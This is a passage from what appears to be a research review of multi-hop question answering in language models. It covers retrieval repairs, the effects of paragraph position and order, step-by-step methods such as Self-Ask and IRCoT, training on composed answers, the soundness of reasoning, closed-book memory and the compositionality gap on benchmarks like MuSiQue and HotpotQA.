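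| Where the system intervened | More passages | Reranking |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 51.9% | 51.8% |
| At every hop | 54.6% | 60.9% |
| Only at hops the classifier flagged | 55.6% | 60.3% |

Reranking raised accuracy by 25.3 points on retrieval failures, and adding passages raised it by 8.6. Neither helped with extraction failures, where accuracy fell by half a point. The classifier flagged half of the hops, and repairing only those gave about the same overall accuracy as repairing all of them, with half the extra searches.

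Where passages were added mattered most for three-hop questions. Adding them at every hop lowered accuracy by 2.1 points, while adding them only at flagged hops raised it by 2.1, so unneeded passages can evidently mislead the model at later steps. Four-hop questions gained a lot under either policy. Searching again may therefore narrow the gap between two-hop and four-hop questions, but the improvement doesn't simply grow with chain length, since the gain at three hops was small.

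Bacellar reports that on 66 hand-picked MuSiQue questions, reranking cut the share of searches that kept a particular gold paragraph in the top ten from 78.8% to 9.1%. This is compatible with the fact-grounding study's result if the rerankers scored passages against different queries. A passage about Northern Ireland's currency looks irrelevant to a question about Billy Giles, but fits the sub-question "What currency is used in Northern Ireland?" very well. In the fact-grounding study, reranking happened after the system had written such a sub-question.

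Other repairs follow links between entities instead of relying on wording alone. Bacellar combined an ordinary search with one that moves through a network of people, places and things named in the passages. On two-hop questions, the combined search brought the last-hop paragraph into the top ten results in ten cases where the ordinary search had missed it, and never dropped one that the ordinary search had found. On three- and four-hop questions, where help was needed most, it gained five and lost five.

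Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Question-Adaptive Graph Learning for Multi-hop Retrieval Augmented Generation*, train a network that links entities, sentences and whole documents. Each item takes in information from its neighbours, weighted according to the question. They report improvements of up to 33.8% on questions with many hops. Unlike Bacellar's advantage, one concentrated on long chains would change the slope.

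### When the model has every text

Models also overlook facts in the text they are given. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* gave models 18 paragraphs and placed the gold paragraphs, which contain the facts needed for the answer, in the first, middle or last third of the context. On two-hop questions, moving the two gold paragraphs further apart within the same third changed accuracy by about 2 points on average. Moving both to a different third changed it by about 8 points. The table gives exact match for two of the models.

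| Model | Hops | All gold paragraphs in the first third | One moved to the middle | All in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 2 | 29.7 | 21.5 | 18.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 3 | 20.9 | 14.1 | 13.5 |
| Ministral-8B | 4 | 19.0 | 14.8 | 16.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2 | 35.7 | 30.1 | 28.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3 | 32.4 | 26.3 | 23.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4 | 33.6 | 31.6 | 27.4 |

At two and three hops, moving a single gold paragraph caused most of the drop in score that came from moving them all. The paper calls this the "Weakest Link Effect", since one overlooked fact is enough to break the chain. The effect doesn't describe Qwen2.5-14B well at four hops, where moving one paragraph lowered the score by 2 points and moving all four lowered it by 6. The model may have been skipping some of the steps, which would make a badly placed paragraph matter less.

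If one badly placed gold paragraph is enough to cause the full loss, as the weakest-link idea holds, position lowers scores at every chain length but explains little of why longer chains fail more often. Each extra gold paragraph adds another chance of a bad position, but even a two-hop question nearly always has at least one in a poor position. When the order is random, all the gold paragraphs fall in the first third only 9.8% of the time with two of them, 2.5% with three and 0.5% with four. A model that loses 11 points from bad placement would therefore lose about 10 at two hops and 11 at four.

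The researchers also told models which paragraphs to use. With one gold paragraph in the middle third, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 21.0 to 32.6 at three hops and from 18.3 to 31.1 at four. Qwen2.5-14B gained 7 and 8 points. The gains were about equal at both lengths, so the instruction mainly raised scores overall. Naming the paragraphs to use also showed the models which ones to ignore, so the gains can't all come from correcting for position.

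When the same study removed all the distractors, the decline mostly disappeared. Averaged over five models, exact match was 36.3 at two hops, 29.7 at three and 35.2 at four. The models were small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and often lost marks for answering in whole sentences. Similar scores across hop counts can also mean that models skip steps, which is easier when only the needed paragraphs are left. But the result agrees with the test built from novels, where accuracy barely fell with more hops once models had only the relevant text.

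An extended chain of thought made Qwen3-8B, a small model that can answer with or without one, less sensitive to distractors. In this mode, it did about as well on two-hop questions when given 18 paragraphs as when given only the two needed to answer. On another benchmark, the model wrote about six times as much text in this mode as it did without extended reasoning.

### Distance and order

Earlier experiments had suggested that the distance between gold paragraphs matters in itself. *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (Baker, Raut and colleagues, 2024) used questions with two to four hops and placed the gold paragraphs at chosen positions in a set of twenty. GPT-3.5 Turbo and a smaller model, MPT-7B, generally did better when the gold paragraphs were next to each other than when distractors separated them.

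In *Masking in Multi-hop QA*, Huang, Vougiouklis and colleagues (2025) kept the last gold paragraph at the end of the context and put up to five distractors between each pair of gold paragraphs. Qwen2.5-7B generally became less accurate as the gold paragraphs got farther apart, unless they had first trained the model on MuSiQue.

In both experiments, separating the gold paragraphs also moved some of them to a different part of the context. With three gold paragraphs at positions 5, 10 and 15, for example, one is in the middle. Distance mattered little within a third of the context, which suggests that position caused much of the earlier effect. Distance could still matter over longer ranges.

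Chain of thought usually raised the accuracy of the two models that Baker and colleagues had tested for distance, but position still made a difference. Summarizing each paragraph reduced the effect of position but lowered overall accuracy, probably because the summaries left out needed facts. Each extra hop requires another fact that a summary can omit, so this repair is risky for long chains.

The order of the paragraphs can matter too. Most current language models process text from left to right, so they can't use later paragraphs when processing earlier ones. If the paragraph on Belfast precedes the one on Billy Giles, the model processes it without the information that links the city to the question. After training on MuSiQue, Qwen2.5-7B answered 58.1% of questions correctly with the paragraphs in their original order. Accuracy rose to 59.5% when Huang and colleagues arranged the gold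 paragraphs in the order of the hops, and fell to 55.7% when they used the reverse order.

Letting the model read the context in both directions during training had a larger effect, raising accuracy to 63.0%. On questions whose first hop the model couldn't answer from memory, this added 7 points at two hops and almost 9 at four, but slightly lowered the score at three. It didn't clearly change how quickly accuracy fell as the number of hops increased.

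### How Self-Ask and IRCoT take one step at a time

Self-Ask and IRCoT address the problem that the search terms needed for later hops are missing from the original question. MuSiQue's question "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" shows how they differ.

With Self-Ask, the model splits the question as it goes:

1. It writes "Where did Billy Giles die?" The system searches for this, and the model reads the results and writes "Belfast".
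2. It writes "Which part of the UK is Belfast in?" After another search, it writes "Northern Ireland".
3. It writes "What currency is used in Northern Ireland?", finds "pound sterling" and gives that as the final answer.

IRCoT searches with statements rather than sub-questions:

1. The system searches for the original question. From the results, the model writes one sentence of reasoning, "Billy Giles died in Belfast."
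2. The system uses that sentence as its next query and adds the new passages to the old ones. The model writes "Belfast is in Northern Ireland."
3. A search with the second sentence brings up passages on Northern Ireland, and the model writes that its currency is the pound sterling. The system stops searching once the reasoning contains an answer.

Both methods put the bridge entity into the next query, but they also carry errors into later steps. If the model wrongly writes "Dublin" at the first step, the later searches will be about Ireland and the answer will probably be the euro.

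Taking one step at a time therefore makes long chains possible but doesn't make each step more reliable. In Liu's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Self-Ask, IRCoT and ReAct each lost about 20 F1 points from two-hop to four-hop questions, while keeping structured notes reduced the loss to less than 15 points.

### Supplying the right sub-questions

The step-by-step system of Trivedi and colleagues lost some points on MuSiQue by splitting questions badly, but it lost most of them in answering the sub-questions. Using MuSiQue's own decompositions raised its F1 score by 9.4 points, which still left it about 41 points short of a perfect score.

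That figure combines all chain lengths. *Compositional Self-Improvement* gives separate results for three sizes of the open model Qwen3.5. The researchers first trained each model on 1,024 single-hop questions. They then compared its answers to whole questions with its answers when given the sub-questions one at a time, with earlier answers filled in. The table shows exact match on the full development set. It also includes results after further training, which the next part explains.

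| Model | Condition | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops | Drop from 2 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | Whole question | 22.4 | 24.0 | 21.4 | 1.0 |
| 2B | Sub-questions supplied | 50.5 | 48.9 | 36.8 | 13.7 |
| 2B | Whole question, after further training | 33.8 | 32.4 | 30.4 | 3.4 |
| 4B | Whole question | 34.0 | 32.7 | 31.8 | 2.2 |
| 4B | Sub-questions supplied | 60.5 | 58.6 | 44.3 | 16.2 |
| 4B | Whole question, after further training | 50.5 | 48.3 | 45.1 | 5.4 |
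| 9B | Whole question | 43.1 | 39.2 | 38.3 | 4.8 |
| 9B | Sub-questions supplied | 63.4 | 55.7 | 43.9 | 19.5 |
| 9B | Whole question, after further training | 59.2 | 50.3 | 51.5 | 7.7 |

Supplying the right sub-questions raised accuracy at every length, but it also made accuracy fall faster as hops were added. The 9B model gained 20 points at two hops and less than 6 at four. With sub-questions, its implied success rates per hop were 0.80, 0.82 and 0.81 at two, three and four hops, almost exactly what steady compounding would produce. When it answered whole questions, the implied rate rose from 0.66 at two hops to 0.79 at four, which suggests that it was skipping steps on the longer ones. Sub-questions make a model work through the chain, which exposes compounding errors that shortcuts had hidden. Accuracy can therefore fall faster with length even when the model is reasoning better.

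### Learning from composed answers

The same study uses sub-questions to produce training data. One example asks when the state where Michael Schwerner died became a right-to-work state. The model first answers where Schwerner died (Mississippi), then when Mississippi became a right-to-work state (1954). The researchers pair "1954" with the original question as a training example, without the intermediate steps. The multi-hop questions come from MuSiQue's training set, and the model generates only the answers.

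Each model went through three rounds of training, on 512 two-hop, 512 three-hop and 512 four-hop questions. In each round, the latest version of the model wrote the answers. Without using the correct answers, a program discarded any that were in the wrong format or appeared in neither the paragraphs nor the question. For comparison, the researchers trained other copies on the model's answers to whole questions, and these improved little.

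Training on composed answers raised the 9B model's score by 16 points at two hops, 11 at three and 13 at four. Four-hop accuracy improved in the first two rounds, before the model trained on any four-hop questions, so some of what it learned carried over to longer chains. But this repair mostly raises scores at every length, and the drop from two hops to four grew slightly for all three models.

The composed answers also show which steps fail when the paragraphs are available. In the four-hop round, the 9B model's answer differed from the reference at 13% of first steps, 25% of second, 28% of third and 39% of last steps. Some later errors follow from earlier ones, but many do not. In the two-hop round, the first step was right in 88% of the cases where the final answer was wrong. Each step was scored against only one accepted wording, so all these error rates are somewhat too high.

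Earlier errors contributed to a larger share of wrong answers in longer chains. In the four-hop round, 47% of the wrong final answers had no error before the last step, compared with 63% at three hops. Improving only the last step would therefore correct a larger share of wrong answers in shorter chains.

### Rewarding the right final answer

Researchers can also train a model by letting it try many solutions and rewarding those that work. The fact-grounding study used a simple form of this, training GPT-4.1-mini on 654 of its own step-by-step solutions that had reached the right answer. Accuracy on MuSiQue rose from 48.1% to 51.6%, about the same gain as from fetching extra passages at flagged hops.

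Reinforcement learning repeats the process, adjusting the model after each batch of attempts. If only a correct final answer is rewarded, the model may never complete a long chain and receive a reward. *Compositional Self-Improvement* demonstrates this with a small model that had to apply five operations to a string of letters. Under reinforcement learning alone, it never produced a correct result. After brief training on composed solutions, 77% of them correct, it succeeded often enough to start learning and reached 19.2% accuracy with half as much generated text.

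Current search agents answer many of MuSiQue's four-hop questions correctly, so they would receive some reward. Reward would be rarer on longer chains. At a success rate of 80% per hop, a system would complete only 11% of ten-hop chains.

Rewarding only the final answer can also teach a model to skip steps. Huang and colleagues tested for this by removing the gold paragraph for the first hop. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on questions whose first hop it could not answer from memory, with and without training on MuSiQue's question-and-answer pairs.

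| Qwen2.5-7B | First paragraph | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, no MuSiQue training | Present | 40.3 | 38.5 | 24.3 |
| Chain of thought, no MuSiQue training | Removed | 14.8 | 27.1 | 24.3 |
| After training on MuSiQue | Present | 63.9 | 57.7 | 56.2 |
| After training on MuSiQue | Removed | 36.2 | 54.4 | 57.2 |

Training cut the drop between two and four hops from 16 points to less than 8. At least part of that reduction must come from shortcuts, because the trained model did just as well on four-hop questions without the first paragraph. The models trained on composed answers may also have learned shortcuts, since the 9B version's implied success rate per hop still rose from 0.77 at two hops to 0.85 at four.

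## Does the reasoning get worse as chains grow, even when the answer is right?

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model's reasoning gets worse on longer chains. Many models write out a chain of thought before answering, and researchers can compare those steps with the ones the question requires. Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues (2025), in *Hop, Skip, and Overthink*, did this by hand for HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA. Most of the models they tested reasoned less well as MuSiQue's questions required more hops, but the evidence on four-hop questions is limited.

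The study tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and four smaller open models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Annotators counted one hop for each different text a model used, so going back to the same paragraph did not add a hop. They then compared this count with the number of hops the question needed and checked whether each hop was right.

### Seven kinds of reasoning

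Yadav and colleagues began with four loose labels, including "overthinking" and "faulty", but annotators struggled to tell them apart. After two revisions, the team settled on seven categories. The table illustrates these with invented responses to MuSiQue's three-hop question "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?"

| Category | Invented response |
|---|---|
| Right number of hops, all correct | Giles died in Belfast. Belfast is in Northern Ireland. Northern Ireland uses the pound sterling. |
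| Right number of hops, some wrong | Giles died in Belfast. Belfast is in the Republic of Ireland. The Republic uses the euro. |
| Too few hops, all correct | Giles died in Belfast. Northern Ireland uses the pound sterling. |
| Too few hops, some wrong | Giles died in Dublin. Dublin uses the euro. |
| Extra hops at the end ("trailing irrelevance") | The three correct hops, then a look at when the Bank of England opened. |
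| Extra hops before or among the needed ones ("early irrelevance") | Giles died in Belfast. A Belfast shipyard built the Titanic. Belfast is in Northern Ireland. Northern Ireland uses the pound sterling. |
| Misread question | The model thinks the question asks where Giles died, and answers "Belfast". |

Three of the six imperfect responses still reach "pound sterling". Only one of those three leaves out a step, and the other two contain the whole chain plus something extra.

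### From two hops to four

The distilled Llama model with 8 billion parameters showed the clearest decline. Its reasoning was fully correct on 53% of MuSiQue's two-hop questions, 16% of three-hop questions and 9% of four-hop questions. Some decline is expected, because a longer chain has more steps that can go wrong. But if the model got each hop right 73% of the time, as its two-hop result implies, its reasoning would have been fully correct on 39% of three-hop questions and 28% of four-hop questions.

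Larger models were steadier. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did well up to three hops, but at four hops, 45% of its responses included irrelevant steps before or among the needed ones, so its reasoning was fully correct on at most 55% of those questions. The 14-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model had the same rate at four hops, and the 7-billion version reached 73%. Irrelevant steps in these positions were followed by a wrong answer more often than irrelevant steps that came after the needed ones.

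*Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (2026) reports a similar concentration of errors on problems that can have dozens of steps. A few types of error became more common as the number of hops grew, and they accounted for most of the decline in accuracy. The combined share of all other errors changed little.

The MuSiQue percentages probably come from very few questions. Yadav and colleagues sampled 240 questions from the three benchmarks and dropped those whose answer was missing from the text. Their overthinking rates for MuSiQue are all multiples of one sixtieth, which suggests 60 MuSiQue questions per model. The results by length fit a split of 30 two-hop, 19 three-hop and 11 four-hop questions, since 16 out of 30 is 53%, 3 out of 19 is 16%, and the four-hop figures of 9%, 45% and 73% match 1, 5 and 8 out of 11.

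These counts are an inference. Other splits also fit, such as 19, 19 and 22, but a random sample of 60 development questions would have about 31, 19 and 10. (The paper's own total is hard to reconcile with its rates. It reports 1,080 responses, or 180 questions, while the rates for the three benchmarks imply 203.)

If there were 11 four-hop questions, Claude's 45% represents five responses, and one more or fewer would have moved it by nine points. The 8-billion-parameter model's reasoning was fully correct on 16 of 30 two-hop questions and 4 of 30 longer ones, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Its further drop between three and four hops is only one or two responses. The samples are too small to show whether that further drop is real, or whether the model's reasoning declined faster than steady compounding of errors would predict.

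People made all of these judgments. Labelling a MuSiQue response by hand could take about four minutes, so Yadav and colleagues also tried to automate the work with GPT-4.1-mini. Its labels matched the human ones for 47% to 78% of MuSiQue responses, depending on which model had written them. Agreement was 74% to 93% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, but most models' reasoning there was fully correct about 80% of the time, so labelling every response "fully correct" would have done nearly as well. Such automatic labels are too unreliable to make up for the shortage of four-hop questions.

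### How often models overthink

Annotators flagged overthinking separately from the seven categories. They flagged a response if it included details from the gold paragraphs that didn't help answer the question, or if it checked the same entity or relation more than twice.

| Model | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Llama, 8B | 29.3% | 41.2% | 48.3% |
| Distilled Llama, 70B | 12.0% | 19.1% | 41.7% |
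| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 41.3% | 26.5% | 61.7% |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 28.0% | 30.9% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 18.7% | 27.9% | 53.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22.7% | 22.1% | 36.7% |

Every model overthought most often on MuSiQue, where the average rate was 49%, compared with 25% on HotpotQA. More hops may be part of the reason, but MuSiQue also has twice as many paragraphs per question. Unlike overthinking, extra hops were most common on HotpotQA, whose questions need only two hops. Yadav and colleagues attribute this to distractors that lead models to keep exploring. Comparison questions also encouraged models to look up both sides when one was enough.

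The paper calls overthinking "a systematic driver of reasoning collapse" and states that it almost always led to a wrong answer on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. The second claim can't be right for 2WikiMultiHopQA, where the paper also reports near-perfect accuracy. A model that overthinks on 19% to 41% of questions but answers almost all questions correctly must usually be right when it overthinks. On MuSiQue, overthinking did accompany many wrong answers, but the difficulty of the questions could explain both.

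### Is an extra step an error?

An extra step can be a sensible check. If the twenty paragraphs given with a MuSiQue question mention two people called Giles, a careful reader would look at both before going on. Under the seven categories, the extra look could count as an irrelevant hop even though it helped rule out a mistake.

On MuSiQue, DeepSeek-R1 answered very accurately, but a much smaller share of its reasoning counted as fully correct. The treatment of extra steps probably explains part of this gap. On questions that require an unstated inference, 37% of its responses had trailing irrelevance, meaning that they added irrelevant steps after completing every required one. Those responses are wordy, but they don't show that the model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning.

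DeepSeek-R1 is also an exception to the paper's claim that right answers came "almost exclusively" from fully correct reasoning. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly and its reasoning is fully correct on 50%, at least 30% of its responses must have a right answer but imperfect reasoning.

Adding checks and measuring accuracy is a better test of whether checking helps. In *SAFE*, Kwon, Yoon and Hwang (2026) had five small models write their reasoning one step at a time under three conditions. In the first, nothing checked the steps. In the second, the model checked each of its own steps and revised any it flagged as wrong. In the third, a separate model, trained on examples of valid and faulty steps, checked each step and suggested corrections. The table shows the percentage of answers that a language model judged correct, for these five models and two newer ones.

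| Models and questions | No checks | Model checks itself | Separate checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small models, three benchmarks | 76.7 | 75.2 | 85.6 |
| Five small models, MuSiQue | 63.9 | 63.3 | 75.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, 100 MuSiQue questions | 82 | 74 | 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 100 MuSiQue questions | 71 | 71 | 76 |

Only one of the five small models, Llama-3.1-8B, improved when it checked its own steps, gaining almost 8 points. The other four lost 3 to 6 points. On exact match, however, self-checking raised the average from 48.9 to 52.4, perhaps by making answers shorter. The separate checker helped much more, although it had the advantage of training on the same three benchmarks. Most of its benefit came from telling the model how to fix a step rather than explaining what was wrong with it.

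GPT-5.4 mini did best on MuSiQue with no checks, but its two-point lead over using a separate checker means little with only 100 questions. Extra steps can help or hurt, evidently depending on whether the checker can detect mistakes.

*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) avoids much of this problem by defining harmful overthinking more narrowly, as reaching the right answer and then reasoning to a wrong one. The study tracks whether the answer is correct as the reasoning continues, mainly on tasks that combine text with images. On MuSiQue, the same method would distinguish extra steps that led to a wrong answer from those that only took time, such as looking up the Bank of England and still answering "pound sterling".

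### Do newer models reason better?

Newer models still reason less soundly on MuSiQue than on HotpotQA. In *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to write a plan, list the paragraphs they would use, reason step by step and then answer. A language model checked whether these parts were consistent and whether the cited paragraphs supported the reasoning. GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini-2.5-Flash passed on 77% to 83% of MuSiQue questions and 93% to 96% of HotpotQA questions, so they failed the check about three to five times as often on MuSiQue.

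The number of hops alone would not explain such a large difference. MuSiQue's development questions average 2.65 hops. If the test questions had the same average, and each hop carried the same risk of a flaw as on HotpotQA, these models would have passed on about 91% to 95% of MuSiQue questions. Something else about MuSiQue must also make the reasoning harder, such as its longer contexts or weaker links between facts.

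The pass rates also depend on what the judge checks. When Liu and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B only for reasoning and an answer, without a plan or a list of paragraphs, its pass rate on MuSiQue rose from 58% to 77%. The judge was fairly reliable, agreeing with people on 93% of the individual checks across 500 MuSiQue responses from a model the researchers had trained.

*Omanic* scores the answers to sub-questions instead of the written steps. On its four-hop questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose the right option for 92% to 96% of the first three sub-questions when they used a chain of thought, but only 78% to 80% of the fourth. Errors carried over from earlier steps explain little of this drop. Without a chain of thought, models got the fourth step wrong 28.3% of the time when they were given the correct earlier answers, and 33.0% when they relied on their own.

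The last sub-question may be harder than the others, so the drop at the fourth step doesn't show that a sub-question becomes harder when it comes later in a chain. In one example, the earlier steps lead to Ireland and the number 35, and the last asks which Irish political party was founded 35 years before 1968. To answer, a model has to subtract and then recall when several parties were founded.

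None of these studies scores newer models' written steps separately for MuSiQue's two-, three- and four-hop questions. The difference between benchmarks has lasted, but it is unknown whether the decline that Yadav and colleagues found within MuSiQue has also lasted.

### Right answers with flawed reasoning

Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, provide the best evidence on how often a right answer comes with flawed reasoning. They collected 2,598 responses from three open models, and two people labelled each one independently. A response counted as reliable if it met three conditions:

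- The paragraphs or earlier steps supported every step.
- The reasoning addressed the question asked.
- The reasoning established the answer given.

The models answered 2,114 questions correctly, but only 1,914 responses were reliable, so at least 200 of the right answers (9.5%) came with flawed reasoning. In 28 of these, the reasoning didn't address the question or establish the answer, and in the rest at least one step lacked support. An unsupported step may still be true. For example, a model would lose marks for stating from memory that Belfast is in Northern Ireland if that fact wasn't in any of the paragraphs.

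The opposite failure occurred in 69 responses, where sound steps led to the right answer but the model gave a different one. For example, one question asks whether the director of "Please Give" or the director of "Moonstruck" was born first. Qwen3-8B correctly worked out that Norman Jewison, who directed "Moonstruck", was born in 1926 and Nicole Holofcener, who directed "Please Give", in 1960, but it answered "Please Give".

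The results differ sharply by benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol scored the responses in the table below, using the same guidelines as the human annotators. The last column gives the smallest possible share of right answers with flawed reasoning, calculated from the percentages of right answers and reliable responses.

| Model | Benchmark | Right answers | Reliable responses | Right answers with flawed reasoning |
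|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 2WikiMultiHopQA | 92.4% | 90.6% | 2% |
| Qwen3-8B | HotpotQA | 91.9% | 85.0% | 8% |
| Qwen3-8B | MuSiQue | 55.3% | 32.2% | 42% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2WikiMultiHopQA | 96.4% | 96.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | HotpotQA | 94.9% | 91.9% | 3% |
| Qwen3-32B | MuSiQue | 65.9% | 52.5% | 20% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 2WikiMultiHopQA | 84.2% | 80.9% | 4% |
| Ministral-3-8B | HotpotQA | 87.4% | 76.3% | 13% |
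| Ministral-3-8B | MuSiQue | 49.4% | 24.7% | 50% |

On MuSiQue, between a fifth and a half of these models' right answers came with flawed reasoning. The models are small and could not use their extended reasoning modes, so the share is probably lower for the strongest current models.

Reasoning was most reliable on 2WikiMultiHopQA, even though a typical question in the original sample had four supporting paragraphs there, compared with three on MuSiQue and two on HotpotQA. But many of 2WikiMultiHopQA's questions are like the one about the two films, where a model follows two separate two-step chains and compares the results. Its typical context was also much shorter, at 470 words compared with 1,671 on MuSiQue. Long chains of dependent steps and long texts therefore remain plausible causes of worse reasoning, but the number of facts alone does not.

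Chu and colleagues first removed every question whose paragraphs did not clearly establish a single answer, so faulty questions can't explain the MuSiQue results in the table. They kept 333 of 400 HotpotQA questions but only 255 of 600 from MuSiQue. They most often rejected questions because a link between facts was missing or the question was ambiguous. Their standard was evidently much stricter than that of Tao and colleagues, whose audit excluded only seven of 80 MuSiQue questions.

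The strict standard matters when scoring reasoning because a model may guess the intended answer to a question with a missing link, but it can't write a fully supported chain of steps. Kwon and colleagues used a language model to search for such a chain and found none for 14% of MuSiQue's development questions, compared with 3% of HotpotQA's. Yadav and colleagues removed questions only when the answer was missing, so faulty questions may have caused some of the faulty reasoning they recorded. Missing links may also have made the decline from two hops to four look steeper, since each extra hop adds another link that could be missing.

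Knowing the right answer does little to help a language model find a faulty step. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, asked four language models to find mistakes in step-by-step solutions, both with and without being shown the correct answer. In 11 of 12 comparisons, seeing the answer made no significant difference. One model, o4-mini, located the first mistake 67% of the time with the answer and 66% without it.

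### Do the written steps show how the model got its answer?

Even if a model's written steps are sound, it may not have used them to reach its answer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores measure whether the written reasoning is consistent and supported, not what happened inside the model.

When Tao and colleagues removed the supporting sentences from one article in HotpotQA questions, three current models kept about 83% of their right answers. So a model that writes down a fact from each article could often have reached the same answer without one of those facts, though it may still have used it.

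Chu and colleagues tested the connection between the written steps and the answer more directly on 286 questions. They kept each question and its paragraphs the same but changed the steps so that they led to a different answer. Before further training, the three models favoured the answer that matched the steps in both versions for about 75% of the pairs. In the remaining pairs, a model may have relied on the paragraphs, which still supported the original answer. The steps therefore seem to influence most answers, but a model can also take its answer straight from the paragraphs and write steps it didn't need.

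## How many hops can a model take from memory, without writing its steps?

If a model can write steps it didn't need, it may be able to answer without writing any. It may not always need the paragraphs either, because HotpotQA and MuSiQue both draw on Wikipedia, which language models are trained on. Testing a model without the paragraphs shows how much it remembers, and also requiring an immediate answer shows how many remembered facts it can combine without writing its steps.

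### Scores without the texts

Kim and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini 1,000 questions from each benchmark without any texts to read. It scored 39.7 F1 on HotpotQA and 21.7 on MuSiQue. GPT-5 scored 37.6 F1 on MuSiQue, with an exact match on 25% of questions. That exact-match rate is no higher than the 27% Fang and colleagues found for the older GPT-4o, but the two tests may have used different questions and prompts.

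A model's closed-book score, measured without the texts, is the most that memory alone could contribute to its score with them. If a model scores 60 with the texts and 38 without them, at least 22 points depend on the texts. Memory could explain the other 38, but the model may also have found those answers by reading. Kim and colleagues checked this on 634 MuSiQue questions with reliable labels by making their search system, which used GPT-4o-mini, cite a document for every answer. The system scored 61.7 F1 with this rule and 61.9 without it, so the texts supported nearly everything it got right.

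Closed-book scores also don't show how often a model remembers some of the facts a question needs but not all of them. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of remembering each fact, independent of the others. It could answer only 24% of four-hop questions closed-book, but on average it would need to look up just 1.2 of the four facts. Models seem to have this kind of partial memory in practice. When GPT-5 wrote queries for Kim and colleagues' system, it often supplied bridge entities that no search had found. A strong model may therefore need to read much less to answer a four-hop question than its closed-book score suggests.

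The score also depends on whether the model guesses. *From Crawled to Published* (2025), a paper on how websites could serve their content to AI systems, tested a model on a version of HotpotQA. With its usual prompt but no texts, the model answered nothing correctly. When required to give its best guess, it got 67% right, compared with 86% for the system with retrieved texts. A closed-book score of zero can therefore reflect a model declining to answer rather than a lack of knowledge.

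### Did models see the questions themselves?

A model that answers a HotpotQA question closed-book may have learned the facts from Wikipedia, or it may have seen the question with its answer. Both benchmarks are public, so their questions could easily be in training data. The evidence for this is indirect, because the signs of memorization that Fang and colleagues found can have other causes.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans write in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) that memorized answers can explain most, but not all, of models' success at answering two-hop questions in general without written steps. They also warn against strong conclusions, because filtering documents on the scale of a training set is very hard. Even a thorough search for HotpotQA's exact wording could miss a web page that states the same answer in other words.

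### Replacing the facts

Changing the facts in the texts tests more directly how much memory helps a model that is given those texts. In *Cofca*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 replace names and other key phrases in 300 Wikipedia passages. They then translated the passages into Chinese and back to change the wording, and checked the results by hand. Their benchmark, CofCA, has a two-hop, a three-hop and a four-hop question for each passage, all with sub-questions.

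The reasoning model o1-preview scored 82.7 F1 on 300 ordinary HotpotQA questions and 72.4 on 300 from MuSiQue. On CofCA, it scored 68.5 at two hops, 66.1 at three and 62.3 at four. Wu and colleagues see the lower scores as a sign that the older benchmarks are in models' training data. However, they did not search any training data, and CofCA's questions may be harder, since a language model wrote them from different passages.

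A better comparison uses 300 more passages from HotpotQA and tests models before and after each stage of rewriting, always with two-hop questions.

| Model (F1) | Original passages | Names and key phrases replaced | Wording changed as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 72.4 | 66.8 | 60.2 |
| Gemini Pro | 68.4 | 60.3 | 58.4 |
| GPT-4 | 78.6 | 70.5 | 67.3 |
| o1-preview | 86.9 | 78.4 | 74.7 |

These models lost 6 to 9 points when the facts were replaced and another 2 to 7 when the wording was changed. Memory of the facts is unlikely to explain the second drop, because the first stage had already made it useless. Familiar sentences may have helped the models find the right place in a passage, or the double translation may have made the text harder to follow. GPT-4's replacements could also have damaged the passages, so memory may account for only part of the first drop.

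Memory seems to add much less to a normal score than you might expect from closed-book results. GPT-4 lost less than 6 points of exact match when the facts changed, yet its successor, GPT-4o, can answer 41% of HotpotQA questions closed-book. Such a model must also be able to answer most of the questions it knows from memory by reading.

### The compositionality gap

The compositionality gap measures whether a model can combine facts it already knows. It is how often a model gets the full question wrong when it answers every sub-question correctly. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) credits the measure to Press and colleagues, who also devised Self-Ask. They found a gap of about 40% in the GPT-3 models of 2022. Larger models knew more single facts, but the gap did not shrink.

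Wu and colleagues recorded which sub-questions each model answered correctly on CofCA's two-hop questions, so we can calculate the gap for later models. GPT-4, for example, answered both sub-questions correctly for 48.6% of the questions. For 12.3% of all questions, it answered both correctly but got the whole question wrong, so its gap is 12.3 / 48.6, or 25%.

| Model | Both sub-questions right | Compositionality gap | Right answers with a wrong sub-answer |
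|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 22.6% | 41% | 57% |
| Gemini Pro | 24.0% | 38% | 61% |
| GPT-4 | 48.6% | 25% | 18% |
| o1-preview | 55.0% | 18% | 16% |

The stronger models had smaller gaps and fewer cases where the final answer was right but a sub-answer was wrong. These models were given the passage, which should make joining facts easier than it was for the GPT-3 models, which worked from memory. Answers were scored by exact match on 300 questions, so some of the remaining gap may come from wording.

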